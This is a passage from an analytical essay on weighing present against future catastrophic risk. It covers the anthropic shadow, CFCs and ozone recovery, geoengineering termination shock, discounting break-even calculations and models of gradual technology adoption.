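The second row contains the shadow effect. If we take survival for granted, a single eruption fits the higher chance about four times as well as the lower one. But humanity would hardly ever have survived under the higher chance, and when we count both facts, the evidence favours the lower chance by about 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by exactly the same ratio, although survival plays no part in that case. Looking only at the second row is a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how likely something was before the latest evidence.

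Thomas also answers the objection that survivors could not have observed anything but their own survival. He imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She could have discovered that the Earth was dead, so she can clearly treat its survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she knows about eruptions. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is evidence about volcanoes, so Jack can draw the same conclusion as Jill.

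The weakest point is an assumption about how people should reason from their own existence. Some philosophers think that finding that you are a particular person can be evidence about how many people there are, and an eruption that ends humanity changes that number. If so, even Jill's estimate might need adjusting. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on this question, but he acknowledges that it is contentious.

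If Thomas is right, the limits on natural extinction that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated need no correction for survivorship, and the collider argument regains its force. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had tried to avoid the shadow by using the Earth's late formation as evidence. They found with 95% confidence that such disasters happen in our region of space less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas counts the region's whole survival since the Big Bang and gets a more reassuring limit of 4.5 billion years.

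For nuclear war, survivorship bias is small on either view, and a much smaller problem than the shortness of the record. Even if one nuclear war in ten ended humanity, the true risk would be only about 11% higher than the recorded rate, according to the formula of Ćirković and colleagues.

Thomas's argument doesn't justify drawing an optimistic lesson from past technologies. Surviving ten of them is good evidence against a 50% risk of extinction from each, since the chance of surviving all ten would have been 1 in 1,024, but it favours a 1% risk over a 10% risk by only 2.6 to 1. It is also weak evidence about a new technology that differs from the old ones, and people still tend to choose examples that ended well.

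### CFCs: safer first, more dangerous later

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, reversed the usual order, lowering risk before they raised it. Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks could poison the people nearby. Around 1930 American chemists introduced CFCs, which don't burn and are barely toxic in normal use, and refrigerators became safer almost at once.

CFCs were safe to use in kitchens because they are chemically stable, but that stability also allows them to reach the ozone layer and damage it. Nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so over several years they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from most ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, and scientists discovered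 the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) identifies man-made chemicals as the hole's primary cause.

In 1960 CFCs would have seemed to meet most of the six conditions. They reduced a real danger, the protection spread as fast as the refrigerators did, and there was no visible period of raised risk that needed to end. The end-state reading would also have seemed to hold, but the yearly risk had not settled, because CFCs were still accumulating in the air. So the conditions can miss a delayed danger unless one also asks what the technology leaves behind. Asking this would also have helped with rubella vaccination in Greece, where the harm built up unseen too.

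In 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which restricts these chemicals, and every country has since ratified it. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA later simulated a world without such controls, and it lost about two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The damage could be corrected because it was gradual and measurable, a few companies made most CFCs, and substitutes were feasible.

Even so, recovery is slow. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO), cites a 2022 assessment that forecasts ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals over the Antarctic peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to where they were before the hole appeared. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing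 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. WMO (2026) ranks it as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. One good year is weak evidence because the size of the hole also depends on the weather, but it fits the longer decline in the chemicals.

The treaty still needs attention because it exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of this material would escape. Emissions have been higher, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that they could help delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

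One group of replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), spares the ozone layer but strongly warms the climate. In 2016, governments agreed to phase them down, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). Replacing a harmful technology lowered one risk and raised another, though governments acted sooner this time.

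### Solar geoengineering and termination shock

Solar geoengineering could follow a similar course to CFCs, with the danger coming even later. The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release particles, or gases that form them, high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight into space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth in the same way for a year or two. Aerosol injection would reduce warming quickly but wouldn't remove the carbon dioxide that causes it.

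Some side effects would begin at once. ScienceAlert describes simulations in which 20 years of injection lowered global temperatures by 0.5°C but returned October ozone over Antarctica to its 1990 level, about a third of its level before human interference. It also reports warnings of disrupted monsoons in Africa and Asia and a drier Amazon. *Middle atmosphere chemical and dynamical effects in the CCMI-2022 stratospheric aerosol injection scenario* (Jörimann, Sukhodolov and colleagues, 2026) also describes possible changes in ozone and in regional temperature and rainfall. The ozone loss would probably be smaller if injection began later, because the particles do much of their damage by helping leftover chlorine react, and that chlorine is slowly disappearing.

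A different danger builds up while the method works. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, so they need constant replacement, but much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. If injection stopped suddenly, the warming it had been offsetting would occur within a decade or two, which researchers call termination shock. Ecosystems and farmers would have much less time to adapt than if the same warming had come gradually.

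Suppose, for illustration, that greenhouse gases would warm the world by 0.25°C a decade and injection cancels all of it. After 40 years, injection would be offsetting 1°C, and if that warming returned over ten years, the world would warm at four times the original rate. After 80 years, it would be offsetting 2°C, and the rate would be eight times the original. If the chance of a lasting stop were 0.5% a year, the cumulative chance would be 18% over 40 years and 33% over 80. The damage from a stop would keep growing even though the yearly chance of one stayed the same.

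Geoengineering easily meets the first condition, since climate change is already a substantial danger, but it fails the last because its protection needs constant effort. The remedy for termination shock also lies outside the technology. If countries cut emissions and removed carbon dioxide from the air, operators could gradually phase out the injections. If cheap cooling made governments less willing to cut emissions, the hidden warming would grow and it would take longer to end the injections safely.

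Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock is less likely than people often assume. An interruption of a few months would do little harm, and several countries could keep spare aircraft ready to resume flights. This argument is convincing for a technical failure or a quarrel over who pays, but less convincing for a great war or a severe pandemic, which could stop every country's flights for years. Seth Baum and colleagues called this a "double catastrophe" in 2013, because the rapid warming would arrive while people were still struggling with the first disaster.

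## How to weigh higher risk now against lower risk later

Whether termination shock is a good reason to reject geoengineering depends on what would happen without it, how likely a long interruption is, and how much weight distant harm deserves. Similar judgments arise with any technology that raises risk at one time and lowers it at another. It helps to make them separately and in a fixed order:

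1. Choose the counterfactual.
2. Fix the harm and the period that count.
3. Separate transition risk from state risk.
4. Estimate the residual risk, and the chance that the world ever reaches it.
5. Find the break-even point.
6. Change the inputs and see whether the answer survives.

### Choosing the comparison

Comparing a world with a technology to a world that never has it makes sense only if somebody could prevent the technology from being built. That may be possible for mirror life, since few laboratories have the skills to make it. If others would eventually build the technology anyway, the fair comparison is between having it now and having it later. If a protective invention is on its way, the later date should be after that invention arrives.

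Clancy gives the example of a philanthropist who funds reforms that speed up science, so that people learn to engineer deadly viruses sooner. If nothing else changes, the grants have only made the danger arrive earlier. But if advanced AI was about to provide a defence, the danger now arrives before it, and the grants have led to attacks that would otherwise never have succeeded.

People who want to build a risky technology often argue that someone else will build it anyway. Testing this argument requires knowing how likely the rival is to build it and how much going first would reduce that likelihood. Suppose their own launch carries a 3% risk of catastrophe and the rival's carries 5%. If going first would stop the rival completely, it lowers the total risk as long as the rival was more than 60% likely to build. If the rival would build regardless, going first raises the total risk from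 5% to nearly 8%. If the rival is 80% likely to build, going first has to cut that chance to about 20% to break even. Each side can make this argument about the other, and if both act on it, both build.

The harm and the period both have to stay the same throughout the calculation. For asteroid deflection, the break-even level of misuse is 200 times higher if the harm is a billion deaths instead of extinction, so switching between the two partway through can change the conclusion.

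State risks are the dangers that would remain if all further work stopped today, and delay prolongs them. Transition risks come from steps that people could still postpone or make safer.

### Will the later fall happen?

The estimate of residual risk is a forecast, and so is the claim that the world will reach that level. Someone who predicts that risk will fall should be able to say what will cause the fall, who will pay for it and when it should begin.

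*The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), a lecture by the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh, gives several reasons why societies may spend too little on protection. Each country is tempted to let the others pay, and companies profit more from powerful technology than from safeguards that also benefit their rivals. Governments also have less to show voters for preventing a disaster than for responding to one.

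On the other hand, some evidence suggests that rich societies buy more safety. Clancy notes that health has taken a rising share of research and of total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations has risen sharply since 1970. But most of these precautions address dangers that people have already experienced, so they are weak evidence about a danger that has never occurred.

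The estimate should also include dangers that nobody has identified yet. Leigh points out that a century ago no one worried about nuclear weapons, climate change or engineered viruses. A forecast that lists today's risks and shows each one shrinking will probably underestimate the residual risk.

### Finding the break-even point

The worked example at the beginning used a baseline hazard of 0.1% a year and a technology that carries a one-off risk of 3%, then halves the hazard to 0.05%. The two paths broke even after about 61 years, but that calculation compares only the chances that humanity survives to a chosen date. Another approach is to value every year that humanity survives, giving later years less weight.

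Let ρ be the discount rate, so that a year of survival t years from now counts for e^(−ρt) of a year today. If the hazard is h, humanity reaches that year with probability e^(−ht). Adding up all future years gives the future a value of

V = 1/(ρ + h),

measured in years of life as it is now. Without the technology, h is 0.001. With it, humanity has a 97% chance of getting through the step, and h is then 0.0005. The technology is worth having if

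0.97/(ρ + 0.0005) > 1/(ρ + 0.001).

Multiplying out gives 0.97ρ + 0.00097 > ρ + 0.0005, which simplifies to 0.03ρ < 0.00047. The technology is therefore worth having only at discount rates below about 1.6% a year.

This assumes that the hazard is certain to fall. Let q be the chance that it does, and suppose that otherwise it stays at 0.1%. At a discount rate of 1%, the future is worth 1/0.0105 = 95.2 years if the hazard falls and 1/0.011 = 90.9 years if it doesn't. The condition becomes

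0.97 × [95.2q + 90.9(1 − q)] > 90.9,

which requires q to be at least about 65%. With no discounting, the two values are 2,000 and 1,000 years, and the same working gives a q of only about 3%.

The answers differ so much because discounting removes most of the benefit of lowering the hazard. Without discounting, halving the hazard doubles the expected value of the future, so a 3% risk of losing everything is worth taking for slightly more than a 3% chance of doubling that value. At a discount rate of 1%, halving the hazard adds less than 5% to the value of the future.

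| Discount rate per year | Value without the technology | Value with it, if the fall is certain | Chance of the fall needed | Highest one-off risk worth taking, if the fall is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 years | 1,940 years | 3% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 167 years | 176 years | 34% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 90.9 years | 92.4 years | 65% | 4.5% |
| 1.5% | 62.5 years | 62.6 years | 96% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 47.6 years | 47.3 years | Not worth having | 2.4% |

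The top row is the most doubtful because it depends on the hazard staying at exactly 0.05% for thousands of years, and nobody can forecast that far ahead.

### Varying the inputs

The highest acceptable discount rate is a convenient measure of how strong the case is for accepting a one-off risk now to reduce the yearly hazard later. If the reduction is certain and immediate, this rate equals the reduction in the yearly hazard divided by the one-off risk, minus the baseline yearly hazard. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

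| Change to the example | Highest discount rate at which the technology is worth having |
|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| The one-off risk is 1% | 4.9% |
| The one-off risk is 6% | 0.7% |
| The hazard falls only to 0.09% | 0.2% |
| The hazard falls 20 years after the step | 1.2% |
| The hazard falls 50 years after the step | 0.9% |
| The fall is only 50% likely | 0.8% |

Small errors in the residual hazard distort the result the most here, as they did in the simpler calculation. If changing one input within its plausible range reverses the answer, the decision depends on that input, and the next task is to learn more about it.

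The calculation should also cover the case where the expected fall in hazard doesn't come and the hazard rises instead. If it settles at 0.2%, twice the baseline, then at a discount rate of 1% the fall has to be about 87% likely to justify the technology, instead of 65%. With no discounting, the required probability rises from 3% to 35%, so a small chance of the fall is no longer enough even for someone who cares equally about every future year.

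### Whose years count, and how much

Economists discount future income partly because people will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. That is no reason to discount the value of their being alive. The chance of extinction is a better reason to discount it, but the hazard rate in the formula already includes that chance. The remaining reason is pure time preference, which means caring less about a year simply because it comes later.

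Leigh objects that a discount rate of 5% a year would make Christopher Columbus worth more than all 8 billion people alive today. Even the break-even rate of about 1.6% halves the weight of a life every 44 years, so one life today outweighs about 2,500 lives 500 years from now.

Someone who rejects pure time preference can still discount the future. Clancy's 2% yearly chance that the world changes beyond recognition has the same mathematical effect as pure time preference, but it expresses doubt about the forecast rather than indifference to later people. Someone who accepts that figure would narrowly reject the technology in the example, even if they believe all lives matter equally.

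The next choice is whether to count people who may never exist. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts them fully. It argues that a technologically advanced civilisation could support so many people that each year of delay forgoes a vast number of good lives. Bostrom still put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because the future could last billions of years. A delay of ten million years would lose less than 1% of it, so he held that such a delay would be worth accepting to cut existential risk by one percentage point.

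On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for somebody who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills, but people who are never born as a result lose nothing. Bostrom adopts this view in his 2026 paper on superintelligence, so that paper favours much shorter delays than the earlier one. The two papers don't contradict each other, because their conclusions follow from different moral assumptions.

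In the 3% example, the person-affecting view has nearly the same effect as discounting. If people now alive die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, which gives them 40 years left on average, that rate replaces ρ. It is above 1.6%, so the technology fails for them, because most of the safety it brings would arrive after they had died. It would still pass if it also raised the value of each year of their lives by 1% to 2%.

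Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no value, and points out that people hope to be good ancestors. But a decision-maker can take extinction seriously without settling that question. Leigh cites a calculation by Charles Jones in which spending more than 8% of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI would be justified even if future generations were given no weight. The formula also assumes that each extra year of civilisation is good on balance, which some philosophers doubt once they count animal suffering.

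The distribution of gains and risks can be unfair even when the total is favourable. Suppose a country with a twentieth of the world's people could make its own citizens' lives 10% better by taking a step with a 3% chance of killing everyone. Its citizens would gain more than they lose on average. For the world as a whole, the gain would be 0.5% and the loss 3%, and 19 people in 20 would bear the risk without any benefit. Repeating the calculation for each group would reveal this, and would also have shown how the neighbours were affected in Willan's smallpox case.

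Future people are the largest such group, and as Leigh notes, they can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Lawsuits protect people from many ordinary dangers. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that in many situations, making companies liable for harm works better than restricting research beforehand. Liability can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or pay. Any compensation has to come in advance, for example by giving everyone exposed to the risk a share of the benefits and a say in the decision.

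Giving extra weight to the worst off requires deciding who they are. Bostrom considers people with the fewest years left, which favours the old, and people whose whole lives will be shortest. He rejects the view that a life is complete at about seventy years, which would mean that the young have the most to lose from an early launch of superintelligence and that the best date is later. He argues that old age would lose many of its present drawbacks if medicine could restore youth.

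### Waiting for a safer version

A technology that fails the test today may pass it later. At a discount rate of 2%, the 3% risk is slightly too high to justify building the technology now. If safety work can cut the risk to 1% in twenty years, building it then is worth about 48.1 years of present life, compared with 47.6 for never building it and 47.3 for building it now. If the risk falls steadily, Binder's rule gives the best date to build, but people can also wait for a particular piece of information.

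Suppose the 3% risk is the average of two equally likely possibilities, a true risk of 1% or 5%, and a test could tell which is correct. With a discount rate of 1%, going ahead is right if the true risk is 1% and wrong if it is 5%. Waiting for the test is better than going ahead at once, as long as the result arrives within about 12 years. But the test has no value if the builder would go ahead whatever the result.

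Delays can also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares a society that keeps postponing a launch to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. This could happen even without weakness of will if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, and so always have a reason to prefer a date decades away. A delay is less likely to drag on this way if it ends with a named test or result.

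Bostrom adds that if people call for a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, the public may ignore the next warning. Forecasters who gave a catastrophe a 10% chance may look wrong when it doesn't happen, even though they said it probably wouldn't, so it is important to publish the probability along with the warning.

### Developing protection first

Bostrom also coined the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Its supporters don't have to oppose progress in general. They want quickly adaptable vaccines to be developed before tools for designing viruses, and asteroids to be surveyed before anyone has the means to move them.

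Leigh describes extinction risk as depending on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity. Markets reward dangerous capability more than defensive capacity, so public money can do the most good when spent on defense. For biological defense, he lists wastewater monitoring, rapid diagnostic tests, stockpiles and DNA order screening.

A risky technology may also stop being worth its risk if something safer reduces the danger first. In the 3% example, suppose a harmless invention first cuts the baseline hazard from 0.1% to 0.06%. The risky technology can then remove only another 0.01 percentage points, and at a discount rate of 1% the highest one-off risk worth taking falls from 4.5% to 0.9%.

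The main objection is that nobody can reliably sort technologies into the two kinds. In a 1955 passage quoted by Clancy, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together "that it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He wrote that governments had tried hard to keep military science secret and had succeeded for perhaps five years.

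Clancy replies that a lead of several years could be very valuable if transformative AI is near. That answers the claim that the lead would be short, but not the claim that people may speed up the wrong technology. CFCs, for example, looked protective for forty years. Better models of viruses help both vaccine designers and attackers, and a satellite used to verify a treaty can also be used to find targets.

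The objection applies most strongly to bets on broad fields such as biology or computing, and much less to specific tools that are hard to turn into weapons. Better masks and sewage monitors that detect new viruses give an attacker little help. Funding them first doesn't require a long-range forecast, and they remain useful against natural epidemics even if the feared technology never arrives.

### Adopting gradually

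A society can also start with a small amount of a technology and expand it as evidence accumulates. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy of many industries, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, every industry using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some can't switch back.

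Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) as long as none occurs. An industry should switch to the new technology when its extra output today exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back after a disaster. Industries where misuse would do the least damage should therefore switch first.

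The figures below use their formula with invented inputs. The chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives at a rate of 10% a year. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back. The damage ranges from one to eleven times what the technology produces. The new technology starts 25% more productive than the old one, which grows by 1% a year, and the discount rate is 5%.

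| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Share of industries using it, if it grows 3% a year | Share using it, if it grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 13% | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| 15 | 5% | 28% | 17% |
| 20 | 3% | 54% | 33% |
| 25 | 2% | 100% | 61% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. A faster-growing technology spreads more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong, and because most of its benefits lie in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

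In this model, private companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could ruin a democracy and still be profitable for social media companies. Taxes set separately for each industry would correct both mistakes. If governments can't set such taxes, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough would still help.

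All this assumes that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only through use. In his two-period model, wider use in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and that the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Without learning, people should use the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If they can learn by using it and then withdraw it, these payoffs make full use worthwhile up to a chance of about 39%. (The manuscript's printed formula has a sign error, so these figures are calculated directly from the payoffs.) If they can't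 withdraw it, they should be more cautious. At a 20% chance of harm, the best first step is about 69% of full use.

Using a technology can teach people how to prevent catastrophes only if small failures come before large ones. If the first clear evidence of danger could be a catastrophe, only tests that don't depend on wide use can help.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. They ask how a regulator should treat a company that knows more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks than society is. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and which the regulator revises as information comes in. For example, a regulator might let a new medical AI treat 10,000 patients in its first year and, if no serious problem appears, 100,000 in its second.

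They prove that, within the model, this rule gives the best guaranteed result whatever the company learns and however much it likes risk. The company may want to go faster than society would choose, and the cap prevents that. If it goes slower than the cap, it probably sees a reason to keep its options open, and since it is less cautious than society, society should welcome the restraint. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which left out learning by waiting, the best simple rule was a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experiments.

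The second theorem in the 2026 paper shows that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of these robust rules that the regulator never has a reason to abandon partway through. That is a practical advantage, because companies may otherwise gamble that a strict rule won't last. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the result holds if slower scaling gives people time to reduce the harm as well as learn about it.

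The proof doesn't establish how high the cap should be. The regulator has to work that out from its own estimates of benefit and harm, the same uncertain numbers used in all the earlier calculations. In the model, there is also only one company, and it cannot break the cap. If there are rivals in other countries, capping speed at home could let a less careful one take the lead, so the regulator has to do the calculation about rivals first.

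### Common errors

The most common mistake is to assume that risk will fall later. People do this when they compare today's danger with a safe future without estimating the probability of reaching it. In the 3% example at a 1% discount rate, lowering that probability from 100% to 60% reverses the answer.

Another mistake is to credit the technology with a benefit that would have come anyway. Suppose other inventions would halve the hazard in thirty years without it. The technology then only brings that reduction forward by thirty years, which removes 0.015 from the cumulative hazard, while its initial 3% risk adds 0.0305. The cumulative hazard therefore stays higher than it would have been without the technology, so the risk isn't worth taking even with no discounting. To be worth the risk, the technology would have to bring the lower hazard forward by more than 61 years.

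The opposite mistake is to treat the world without the technology as safe. People can also count extinction risk twice by including it in both the discount rate and the hazard rate.

A quiet start, like the years since Nagasaki, is weak evidence that the danger has passed, though people often take it as proof. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 96% if the yearly risk is 0.4% and 99.5% if it is 0.05%, so ten quiet years do little to show which risk we face.
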